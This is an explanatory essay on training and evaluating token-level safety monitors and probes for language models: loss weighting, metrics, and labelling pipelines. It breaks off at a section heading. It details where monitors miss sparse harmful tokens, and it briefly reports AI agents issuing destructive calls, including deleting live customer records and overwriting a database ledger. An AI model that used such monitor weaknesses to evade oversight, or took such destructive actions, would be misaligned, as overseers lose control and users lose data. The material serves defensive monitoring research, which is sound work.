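# Training safety monitors when the harmful signal sits in a handful of tokens

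## What a monitor is and why a few tokens are hard to learn from

A safety monitor is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs and outputs and flags problems. Companies use monitors to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons, to catch invented facts, and to halt software agents before they do damage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), based on work at Google DeepMind, reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough. Monitors are therefore still needed, though better training could in principle replace them.

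In many failures, nearly all of the text is fine and the problem is in a few words. A long answer about the heart drug digoxin might correctly explain how the drug works and give the right warnings, but list the daily dose as 1.25 milligrams instead of the correct 0.125. A legal memo might cite a dozen real precedents and one invented case with a plausible name and year. An AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling software functions) might work through several hundred harmless steps of a database migration and then issue one call that deletes the live customer records.

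These three cases are invented but plausible. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds to an AI agent. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, show a passage of model-written legal text that mixes supported and fabricated details. They built their monitor with medical and legal uses in mind, where a minor error can have serious consequences.

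A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tokenizer as a function that turns a text into a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Joining the entries restores the text. Under a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, the dose 1.25 is four tokens, namely 1, the decimal point, 2 and 5. Those four are the decisive tokens of the digoxin answer, the few that would have to change for the text to no longer be wrong. In a similar case from finance, *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to make things up less often, treats only the figure as the error in the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024".

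### Probes and text monitors

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. These numbers are the model's activations. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, treat them as a grid, tokens along one side and layers along the other, and ask which cells a classifier should read. A probe is a small monitor that learns from the activations of the model it watches. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations $h_t$ of token $t$ at one layer and computes

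$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. The raw score $z_t$, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −6.2 becomes 0.002. Obeso and colleagues use this formula and read activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

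Probes are attractive mainly because they cost almost nothing to run, since the watched model has already computed the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second, comparably capable model read all the traffic could double the cost. Their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to the internal geometry of a specific checkpoint, so retraining the watched model can change the representations a probe was trained to read.

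A text monitor is a separate language model that reads the text and gives a verdict. It usually writes the verdict as a word such as "unsafe", which takes a lot of compute if the operator wants a new verdict after every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose first version wrote its label this way. The second version applies a linear layer to the guard model's own activations, so one pass over the response gives a score at every token. The arithmetic is nearly the same as a probe's, but the guard model is still a text monitor because it uses its own activations rather than those of the model that wrote the response.

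### What the loss compares

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the monitor is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to the correct label. With $y=1$ for harmful or wrong and $y=0$ for harmless,

$$\ell(y,p) = -\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

When the label is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. If the token is harmful and the monitor gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.002 it is 6.21. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the average loss, and each token's effect on the adjustment depends on the slope of its loss with respect to the logit, which is $p-y$. This slope is close to 0 when the monitor is confidently right about the token, so the token has little effect, and close to 1 in magnitude when the monitor is confidently wrong.

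The formula leaves open what $y$ and $p$ belong to, and there are several possibilities.

Labels and losses can apply to single tokens. Each of the 2,000 or so tokens in the digoxin answer then has its own label and loss, and training lowers the average loss. They can also apply to a span, a run of neighbouring tokens such as the name of a case. Obeso and colleagues include a span loss because annotators tend to mark more than the error itself. For example, an annotator might mark all of "born in 2002" when only the last two digits are wrong.

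Kramár and colleagues label each text as a whole. Their probe combines its readings from all the tokens into one logit, and the loss then compares that logit with the prompt's single label. How the probe combines the readings matters a great deal, because a plain average can dilute the signal from a few alarming tokens to nothing.

When a text monitor writes its verdict, the training label can apply to that verdict. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) train a hybrid monitor that also uses the watched model's stored activations. They append a question about the model's behaviour to a finished transcript and train the monitor to answer Yes or No, using the usual language-model loss, next-token cross-entropy. The loss applies only to that one-word answer and carries no information about which part of the transcript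 made it Yes. A written verdict can also include a location. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) judges an agent's session safe or unsafe and can name the unsafe step.

### Four tokens in two thousand

Suppose the digoxin answer is 2,000 tokens long, and an annotator labels the four tokens that spell the dose as 1 and the other 1,996 as 0. A monitor that never fires is right on 99.8% of the tokens.

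It also does well on the loss, provided it hedges a little. Let it give every token, digit or comma, the same probability of 0.2%. The average loss is

$$-\left(0.002 \ln 0.002 + 0.998 \ln 0.998\right) \approx 0.014.$$

For comparison, an untrained monitor that gives 0.5 everywhere has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. HaloGuard 2.0 starts training at exactly this value because its developers initialized the final layer to zero. Training can therefore remove 98% of the initial loss just by lowering the bias to −6.2, without the monitor learning anything about digoxin or doses.

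At the start, the monitor gives every token a probability of 0.5, so the 1,996 harmless tokens push the bias down with a total gradient of 998, while the four dose tokens push it up with a total gradient of 2. The bias falls until the monitor gives every token a probability of 0.002, where the two sides cancel because 1,996 × 0.002 equals 4 × 0.998.

The four dose tokens still account for about 86% of the loss at that resting point, because each has a loss of 6.21 and each harmless token only 0.002. Learning from them is therefore a little less hopeless than the average suggests. But any further progress has to come through $w$, using a difference between the activations of those four tokens and the rest, and four tokens are not much to estimate a difference from. Their most obvious shared feature is that they are digits, but the answer probably contains plenty of other digits, all of them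 correct, so being a digit doesn't reliably mark a token as harmful.

Min and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a detector to mark errors in mathematical solutions. They found that tokens with a high error score were so sparse in their data that the detector became biased towards low scores everywhere. To counter this, they changed the weights in the loss.

Four wrong tokens in 2,000 is fairly sparse for invented facts. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions and found that wrong tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. At the median, a 2,000-token answer would have 37 wrong tokens. Harmful tokens are sparser in agent sessions. A destructive call of 20 tokens in a session of 100,000 is 0.02% of the text, compared with 0.2% for the wrong dose.

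### Rare tokens and tokens nobody has marked

The four tokens are often unmarked, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. A pharmacist who reads the digoxin answer may simply reject it as unsafe, which leaves one label for 2,000 tokens. This problem is distinct from rarity, though people often confuse the two. A developer can give rare tokens more weight in training if they are marked, but a label on the whole text doesn't show which tokens to weight, so the monitor has to find the decisive ones before it can learn from them.

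A crude solution is to give every token the text's label. For the digoxin answer, that makes 1,996 of the 2,000 positive labels false. Li and colleagues analyse the same mistake in training the language model itself. One bad grade for a whole answer penalises its correct claims along with its wrong ones, and because few are wrong, most of the penalty can fall on the correct ones.

Training on whole-text labels can still produce a good monitor of whole texts, but such a monitor is weaker at detecting harm as it happens. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which describes a safety checker for models that run on a user's own machine, warns that a checker trained only on labels at the final token may judge finished responses accurately and still miss unsafe content as it emerges. This may not matter much for the legal memo, since a lawyer can wait for the end, but it matters a great deal for the agent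 session, where the records are gone by then.

Both difficulties can occur in one dataset. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, labels each unsafe session with its "first hazard step", the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard. When the record doesn't allow that step to be located reliably, *DreamGuard* keeps the session's overall label but excludes the session from its timing measurements. Labels on individual tokens are even harder to get, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls collecting them a main obstacle to training a monitor that works token by token.

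A shortage of harmful texts is a further problem, separate from the shortage of harmful tokens within each text. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam using 1 to 10 spam messages. The probes did better when trained with 1,750 ordinary messages than with equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages. Among the five best kinds of probe, the share of spam caught at a fixed rate of false alarms rose by 9 percentage points on average. With 50 to 150 spam messages, the gain shrank to 1.5 points. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the linear probes already gave the two classes equal weight overall, so the result doesn't carry over directly to wrong doses. It does suggest that having few positive examples hurts more than having many negative ones.

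### Measuring a monitor of rare tokens

Accuracy is no use when a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.8% accurate. Better measures use the scores that a monitor gives. Someone has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, and each threshold has its own recall (the share of harmful items flagged), false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful).

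The most direct measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of harmful items that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless items do. The number of false alarms depends on whether the items are tokens or whole answers. In the digoxin answer, 1% of harmless tokens is 20 false alarms, while 1% of harmless answers is one false alarm per hundred answers. Obeso and colleagues count entities, such as names, dates and citations. At a 10% false positive rate, their best monitor for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the fabricated entities in long answers, which they consider too low for high-stakes use.

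Two other measures summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC, also written AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that its baseline depends on the fraction of positives in the data, so random scores would give about 0.002 for the digoxin answer.

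AUROC and PR-AUC can differ widely when harmful tokens are rare. A monitor might rank 20 harmless tokens of the digoxin answer first, then the four dose tokens, then the remaining 1,976 harmless ones. Each dose token outranks 99% of the harmless tokens, so AUROC is 0.99. But someone reading the alarms in that order sees 20 false ones before the first true one. PR-AUC, computed as the average of the precision at each of the four dose tokens, is 0.11.

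Real monitors show the same gap. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained several classifiers to find the first token of a hallucination, a stretch of invented content. They labelled each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a continuation of one. Their test set for text by the small model SmolLM2 had 10,985 tokens, of which 265 were first tokens. Their simplest classifier, a five-layer neural network that processes each token's activations separately, reached an AUROC of 0.900 on these first tokens but a PR-AUC of 0.330.

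An AUROC of 0.900 means that, on average, a first token ranks below 10% of the other tokens. Here, that is 1,072 of 10,720 tokens, four times the number of first tokens. At the threshold the classifier used, it caught 39% of first tokens with a precision of 0.32. These figures imply about 220 false alarms among the 10,720 other tokens, so two in three alarms were false even though the false positive rate was only 2%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, attribute the problem to an intuitive misreading of this kind of number. Correctly passing 98% of harmless items seems nearly perfect, but most alarms can still be false if there are enough harmless items.

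The classifier's PR-AUC of 0.330 on first tokens is nearly 14 times the chance level of 0.024, which is the share of first tokens in the SmolLM2 test set (265 out of 10,985). Gupta and Buscaldi also give a chance level of 0.266, but that is for continuation tokens, which are far more common. The same classifier has a higher PR-AUC on those, 0.460, but this is only about 1.7 times chance. In text by the larger model Mistral-7B, first tokens are even rarer, and their chance level drops to 0.005.

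| Tokens to find | PR-AUC of the simple classifier | Random floor |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens, SmolLM2 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| Continuation tokens, SmolLM2 | 0.460 | 0.266 |
| First tokens, Mistral-7B | 0.172 | 0.005 |

Dividing each result by its chance floor doesn't make the rows comparable either. The Mistral result would then rank best of the three, at roughly 35 times chance, even though the classifier found fewer first tokens on Mistral's text (26%) and had lower precision there (0.19).

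The choice between AUROC and PR-AUC can decide which monitor a developer picks. Gupta and Buscaldi repeated their test with activations from ten randomly chosen layers instead of the ten they had selected. AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, while PR-AUC rose from 0.330 to 0.380. Recall at the working threshold rose from 39% to 56%, and precision rose slightly. A developer going by AUROC would have kept the monitor that found fewer hallucinations and had a larger share of false alarms among its alerts. This was one random draw of layers and one training run, so it is weak evidence about which layers to use, but it is a clear example of the two measures disagreeing. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when the curves of two classifiers cross, PR-AUC favours the one that does better at low false positive rates.

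Gupta and Buscaldi prefer PR-AUC because the tokens are rare, and so do Min and colleagues. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this common reason is wrong. They write both measures as averages over the scores $t$ of the positive items:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{PR-AUC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

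Here $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $P(\text{score}>t)$ is the share of all items the monitor would flag at that threshold. AUROC counts every ranking mistake equally. PR-AUC divides the false positive rate by the share of flagged items, which is tiny at the top of the ranking, so mistakes among the highest scores count most. The better metric depends on what the alarms are for, not just on how rare positives are.

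The argument is sound, and for many monitors it still supports PR-AUC, but for a better reason. If every alarm on a medical answer goes to a pharmacist who can check 20 a day, only the top of the ranking matters. If an alarm merely sends the agent's next call to a slower, more careful monitor, false alarms do much less harm than a missed deletion, so the main concern is the low-scoring misses, to which PR-AUC gives almost no weight. Reporting recall at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate makes this choice explicit, which is a good reason to report it first. McDermott and colleagues also prove that PR-AUC can favour improvements in whichever group has more positives. For a monitor that covers both wrong doses and invented case names, the easiest way to raise PR-AUC may be to improve on the more common of the two.

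## Labelling the wrong number, the fabricated name and the dangerous call

Training and evaluating a monitor both involve comparing its scores with labels. People read too slowly to mark a few bad tokens in each of tens of thousands of long texts, so developers give most of the labelling to language models, which can spend far more computation on each text than a monitor in live use could. Published labelling pipelines exist for all three running examples.

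### Fabricated names

Obeso and colleagues first collect text that contains many fabrications. They ask the monitored model about narrow topics, request references, and tell it to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible. About 500 of their prompts concern landmark American court cases. They also tried less famous cases, but the models refused so often that the answers contained little to learn from.

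Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then reads each answer and copies out its people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations word for word. It looks for evidence for each one and labels it as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information to decide. The last two labels both count as hallucinated. To count as supported, an entity must exist and be correctly used in its sentence, so a real judge credited with someone else's opinion should fail.

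The annotator has to copy each span exactly so that the label can be matched to the right tokens. Older fact-checking systems rewrite an answer as a list of separate claims, which are easier to check but no longer line up with the original tokens. A program discards any span that doesn't appear verbatim in the answer, which also removes some of the annotator's own inventions. For example, the annotator might flag the sum that Accel Partners invested in Facebook when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners.

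In the legal memo, every token of the invented case name would get the label 1, and the real precedents and the surrounding prose would get 0.

To check the labels, a person independently researched 50 spans and agreed with the annotator on 84% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. The check also can't detect errors that the annotator never marked. To measure how often errors are missed, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant known errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. The pipeline found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

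The annotator correctly labelled all 729 spans with planted errors that it selected for checking. It never selected the other 175 errors, so their tokens pass into training as harmless text. The false flags arise during the checking itself. Some probably come from counting "insufficient information" as hallucinated, since a genuine but obscure citation that the search fails to find gets the same label as an invented one. Real answers may well produce more mistakes of both kinds, since facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to verify.

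### Wrong numbers

Search helps less when a number comes from a calculation. Min and colleagues built the TokenHD pipeline for mathematical solutions. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem, and four other models act as critics, each quoting every faulty fragment it finds in a solution.

The quotations are often inexact. GPT-4.1's quotations matched the solution character for character 96% of the time, but a small DeepSeek reasoning model's matched only 27% of the time, typically because the model had changed the formatting of a formula or a paragraph break. Another model looks up the original passage behind each quotation, in up to three rounds, which raises the average match rate from 64% to 98%. A program then labels a token as wrong if any part of it overlaps a matched quotation.

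Each critic reads the same solution several times, and averaging its readings gives every token a score $a_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1 for critic $k$. The critics' scores then have to become one label. Min and colleagues compare a plain average with a weighted one, whose weights $w_k$ they learn from a small set of solutions with reference labels $s_t$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(s_t-\sum_k w_k\,a_{k,t}\Big)^2\right], \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

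OpenAI's o4-mini gets a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 gets 0.30, QwQ-32B gets 0.09, and the small DeepSeek model gets almost nothing. If o4-mini and GPT-4.1 flag the digoxin dose in every reading and the other two never do, the plain average is 0.5. That doesn't exceed the usual threshold of 0.5, so the dose passes as correct. The weighted score is 0.90, which does exceed the threshold.

The table shows how closely the combined labels match the reference labels on solutions that contain errors. The measure is token-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100.

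| Critics combined | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.21 | 78.16 |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 66.75 | 78.76 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 69.97 | 78.77 |

Removing the two weakest critics improves the plain average by almost ten points but hardly changes the weighted labels. Much of the benefit of weighting therefore comes from ignoring weak critics. o4-mini has a weight of 0.60, so it can outvote the other three critics combined when its own readings agree. The other three still contribute, because detectors trained on the weighted labels did better than those trained on o4-mini's labels alone.

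The reference labels come from GPT-5 and o3, so the score of 78.16 measures agreement with stronger models. Human raters gave the reference labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5, but they had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rating existing labels is also an easier test than marking the errors from scratch.

Min and colleagues also discard any solution with a wrong final answer if the critics found no error in it. This keeps undetected errors from entering the training data as harmless text, but it also removes the subtlest errors, which are the most important ones for training a monitor. The method also requires an answer key, which is available for mathematics problems but usually not for questions about digoxin. A critic can't derive the correct dose from the question and has to recall it or look it up, so a developer labelling medical answers would probably want quoting critics that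 can also search the web.

### Dangerous calls

An agent's session is much longer than a single answer, and a search engine can't be used to check whether a command is harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection AI labelled such sessions to train its Iris Cyber Probe. The training set has 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. Some came from deployment and vendors, and an automated attacker produced the rest by trying to persuade agents to do harmful tasks.

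A language model first reads the whole conversation and divides it into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. It chooses the boundaries from a list of candidates based on paragraphs, sentences and code structure. Text that serves one operation stays together, and a change of intent starts a new chunk.

A judge model then reads each chunk and the conversation before it, and works through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy. When an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all reachable outcomes agree. The probe still reads unlabelled chunks as context, but training computes no loss on them.

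In one session, which resembles the case of the deleted customer records, a user presents the job as routine offboarding of a billing system and asks the agent to overwrite a database ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. The agent reasons about the commands it needs and then issues the call, and both belong to the same harmful chunk.

Alfano and colleagues give the planning tokens and the dangerous call the same label so that training doesn't penalize an early alarm. Suppose only the call were labelled 1, and the monitor gave a probability of 0.9 to the tokens where the agent plans the deletion. The alarm would be correct and would leave time to intervene. But those tokens would be labelled 0, so each would have a loss of 2.30, and training would lower the monitor's probabilities on tokens before the call. With one label for the whole chunk, the loss on each of those tokens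 is 0.105. However, the label doesn't show which tokens in the chunk are decisive, so the loss function has to account for that.

Chunk labels can't show whether an alarm before the first harmful chunk is premature or a response to real early signs of trouble. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe raised its first alarm this early in 279 of 2,828 harmful test sessions. *StepSafe* (2026) has a model mark three points in an unsafe session: the first observable sign of trouble, the boundary, and the last action that someone could still prevent. The correct output is to continue before the first sign, ask between the sign and the boundary, and stop from the boundary on. This scheme seems a better fit for agents whose operators can pause them and ask, though it requires locating three points, while *DreamGuard* needs only one. Even for that one, *DreamGuard*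 uses a model's draft label, two independent human reviewers and a further round to resolve disagreements.

The rule of leaving disputed chunks unlabelled rarely applies. In the test data, the judge left only 99 of 117,290 request and assistance chunks without a label, fewer than one in a thousand. But the judge's verdicts on a chunk can agree and still be wrong. When Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged and the judge had called harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

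People agree fairly well about dangerous calls. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), which evaluates the safety of agents that use tools, human annotators gave identical ratings for the risk of an agent's calls in 91.5% of repeated judgements, compared with 49.6% for the agent's helpfulness. Counting ratings one step apart as agreement raises the risk figure only to 91.7%, so annotators who disagreed usually did so by more than one step. Raw agreement also overstates how well people agree about dangerous calls if most of the calls are plainly safe.

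### Spans longer than the error

All three pipelines mark more than the decisive tokens. In Obeso and colleagues' data, the median span is 5 tokens and a tenth of spans exceed about 13. In the earlier example, "born in 2002", four of the six tokens (counting each digit as one) would be labelled 1 even though they are harmless.

Merging the marks of several annotators can make this worse. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) examines an answer about the history of collage, which the reference text dates to 10th-century Japan. Three annotators marked "5th century BC", one marked only the digit 5, and three marked "wall paintings in Pompeii". Each mark was reasonable, but the merged label covers the whole phrase "5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii", which is wider than any single annotator's mark.

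Some of the width of the labelled spans is deliberate. Min and colleagues instruct their critics not to quote bare symbols or formulas, and they ask human annotators for the smallest clause that makes the error intelligible. For the digoxin answer, that clause might be "the daily dose is 1.25 milligrams". The extra words help locate the error, since a quoted "2" could match dozens of places in the answer. But the words "daily dose" are then labelled 1 here and 0 in every correct answer that uses them.

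Datasets also follow different conventions, so a monitor trained on one can score poorly on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-annotated datasets into one benchmark. Annotators marked 3% of the words as hallucinated in one set of summaries and 47% in another. Different models wrote the summaries, which explains part of the gap, but the annotation guidelines also differed. When Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to find the hallucinations, its marks overlapped 75% of the human spans. Marks that were too long exceeded the human span by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31. A strict comparison of boundaries would count many of these as failures even though the model had found the right problem.

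### Errors with no single wrong token

The decisive tokens are harder to label when the error is a false relation between two real things. Suppose the legal memo cites a real case for a real rule that the case didn't establish. Changing either the case or the rule could make the sentence true, so the tokens for either one could count as decisive.

The annotator used by Obeso and colleagues handles relational errors by marking longer spans of text. Its spans include "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and a longer one about a treaty that the Senate supposedly never ratified because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The academy and the senator are both real, so if either claim is false, the error is in the connection it makes. Obeso and colleagues consider these long spans a minority and list relational errors among the main limits of their method.

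Rykov and colleagues try to narrow the span by breaking each sentence into small, increasingly specific facts. In one example, the sentence "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China" is checked against a text that mentions only China. The text supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", so the method marks "northern". This works when one detail makes a true statement false, but it is less precise when several parts of a fact are unsupported. In another of their examples, a summary blames the traffic app Waze for the deaths of police officers, where the source blamed ambush attacks. A rule that always marked the last detail added would label the deaths, although the simplest correction is to replace "Waze".

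Their results suggest that locating an error is much harder than noticing one. On 100 long answers, the automatic labels reached an F1 of 0.867 against human labels for whole sentences but only 0.569 for spans. Two people marking the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.580, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the span score is low partly because careful people disagree about the right labels.

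Agent sessions have the same problem. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on hallucinations in industrial workflows. The judge and the humans both found a hallucination in roughly 140 sessions, but in 32 of those they disagreed about its type or location. Agreement was low for referential and logical errors, where two qualified reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a claim was invented or wrongly inferred.

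Whether a call is dangerous can also depend on much earlier text. Deleting a customer table is routine on a test copy but disastrous on the live database, and the only sign of which one the agent is using may be a connection setting thousands of tokens earlier. The label belongs on the call, because an alarm is useful there, but the monitor can learn it only if its input includes that setting. This is why Alfano and colleagues give their judge the preceding conversation along with each chunk.

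### When false labels outnumber true ones

An annotator that catches 80.6% of errors and wrongly flags 15.8% of correct entities sounds usable. Whether it is depends on how many entities are wrong to begin with. Let $\pi$ be the share of fabricated entities, $r$ the annotator's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of positive labels that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

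With the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured, 1,000 entities would yield the following labels.

| Fabricated entities | True positive labels | False positive labels | Share of positive labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 242 | 111 | 69% |
| 100 | 81 | 142 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 156 | 5% |

Most positive labels are false when fewer than about one entity in six is fabricated. Prompts that make a model fabricate more often therefore make the positive labels more reliable, as well as supplying more positive examples. If a developer ran the same annotator on a model's legal memos in which one citation in a hundred was invented, 19 of every 20 positive labels would be false.

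Labelling single tokens requires even greater accuracy. Four of the 2,000 tokens in the digoxin answer are decisive, and an annotator with a recall of 80.6% would catch 3.2 of them on average. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining tokens, it would add 20 false positives. Its false positive rate would have to be under 0.16% for correct flags to outnumber false ones.

Missed errors do less damage to the labels as a whole. In the last row of the table, the annotator passed about 836 entities, two of which were fabricated. But those two are a fifth of all the fabricated entities the monitor could have learned from.

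False flags also seem to be the more common mistake in practice. *LEMON* (2026) reports that over-flagging was the main error in its token labels and that clearly missed hallucinations were rare. In *Beyond Final Answers*, the judge wrongly flagged 36 correct sessions and missed 12 faulty ones.

Human labels aren't a reliable standard either. GPT-5-mini entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 human-marked spans in SHAM-Bench. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the misses, and it attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors, which would make about 16% of all human-marked spans wrong. The figure is probably too high, because no expert checked the classification and a model from the same family as the detector may well make the same mistakes.

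Requiring annotators to agree can remove most false positives. Suppose three annotators with the rates above each check the same 1,000 entities, 10 of them fabricated, and a positive label needs all three. If their mistakes are independent, 5.2 correct positives and 3.9 false ones remain, which raises the share of correct positives from 5% to 57% but misses almost half of the fabricated entities. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because language models trained on similar text tend to flag the same claims, and if one search fails to find a citation, the next probably will too. It would be better to have a person review only the entities that one model flags. The reviewer would check about 164 entities rather than 1,000, and their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the model's.

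Wrong labels in the test set also distort the results. In the example with 10 fabricated entities, a single annotator produces 164 positive labels. A perfect monitor would flag the 10 real fabrications and match only 8 of those labels, so its measured recall would be 5%. A worse monitor that had learned the annotator's mistakes would score higher. If a developer can afford careful labels for only some of the data, the test set should get them first. Min and colleagues reserve their most expensive labelling models for it.

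## Weighting tokens by class and by cost

Developers weight tokens in the loss for two reasons. Harmful tokens are rare, so a monitor trained on an unweighted loss may learn little from them. A miss also usually does more harm than a false alarm. A pharmacist loses a minute checking a correct dose, while a patient who takes ten times the right amount of digoxin could die. Rarity is a problem during training, but the difference in harm matters only once someone has to act on the monitor's probability. People often treat the two reasons as one because both lead to the same formula.

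Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss of harmful tokens by a class weight $\lambda_1$ and the loss of harmless tokens by another, $\lambda_0$:

$$\ell_\lambda(y,p) = -\lambda_1\, y \ln p \;-\; \lambda_0\,(1-y)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_\lambda}{\partial z} = \lambda_0\,(1-y)\,p \;-\; \lambda_1\, y\,(1-p).$$

A harmless token pulls the logit down with strength $\lambda_0\,p$, and a harmful token pulls it up with strength $\lambda_1(1-p)$. With both weights at 1, the slope is the usual $p-y$. Only the ratio of the weights affects the balance between the classes, so $\lambda_0$ can stay at 1. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) describes weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency as the common strategy. The digoxin answer has 1,996 harmless tokens and four dose tokens, so each dose token gets a weight of 1,996/4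 = 499.

### What a weight of 499 changes

The table shows the total pull of each class on the bias when the monitor gives every token the same probability.

| Probability for every token | Weight on dose tokens | Pull of 4 dose tokens | Pull of 1,996 harmless tokens | Dose tokens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| 0.002 | 1 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 499 | 998 | 998 | 50% |

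Class weights are usually justified as a way to stop the harmless tokens from outweighing the harmful ones, which happens only at the start of training (the first row). The bias soon settles at −6.2, and from then on the two classes contribute equally to the gradient without any weighting. A developer could avoid the initial imbalance too by starting the bias at −6.2.

After that, the monitor can improve only by changing $w$, the direction in activation space that it uses to score tokens. Wherever the two classes balance at a common probability $p$, the next step in $w$ is proportional to

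$$4\lambda_1(1-p)\,\big(\bar h_{\text{dose}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation of each group. The weight of 499 makes this step 250 times as large but doesn't change its direction. Optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps, which cancels most of the difference in size.

Weighting begins to affect the direction once the scores spread out. Suppose a correct digit elsewhere in the answer scores 4 logits above a typical harmless token. In unweighted training its probability is 0.10 rather than 0.002, so it pulls about 50 times as hard as a comma. In weighted training its probability is 0.98 rather than 0.5, so it pulls only twice as hard. Among dose tokens, weighting widens the difference instead. In unweighted training, a dose token that has already risen 4 logits pulls almost as hard as one that hasn't moved (0.90 against 0.998), but in weighted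 training it pulls only a twenty-eighth as hard. So the unweighted loss mainly corrects harmless tokens that look harmful, while the weighted loss mainly corrects harmful tokens that the monitor still misses.

How much this weight changes the final monitor depends on the model. If a probe could represent the true probabilities exactly and had unlimited data, the weight would raise every logit by $\ln 499 \approx 6.2$ and leave the ranking unchanged. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, point out that a model too simple for its data must make errors, and that the weights influence where it makes them. A linear probe trained on many answers is probably too simple in this sense, so weighting can change its ranking as well as its bias.

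Weighting can't add information, because four dose tokens are still four examples whatever their weight. A class weight also multiplies the loss from wrong labels. If an annotator catches an average of 3.2 of the four dose tokens and wrongly flags 20 others, 86% of the tokens that receive the extra weight are harmless.

### Setting costs at the threshold

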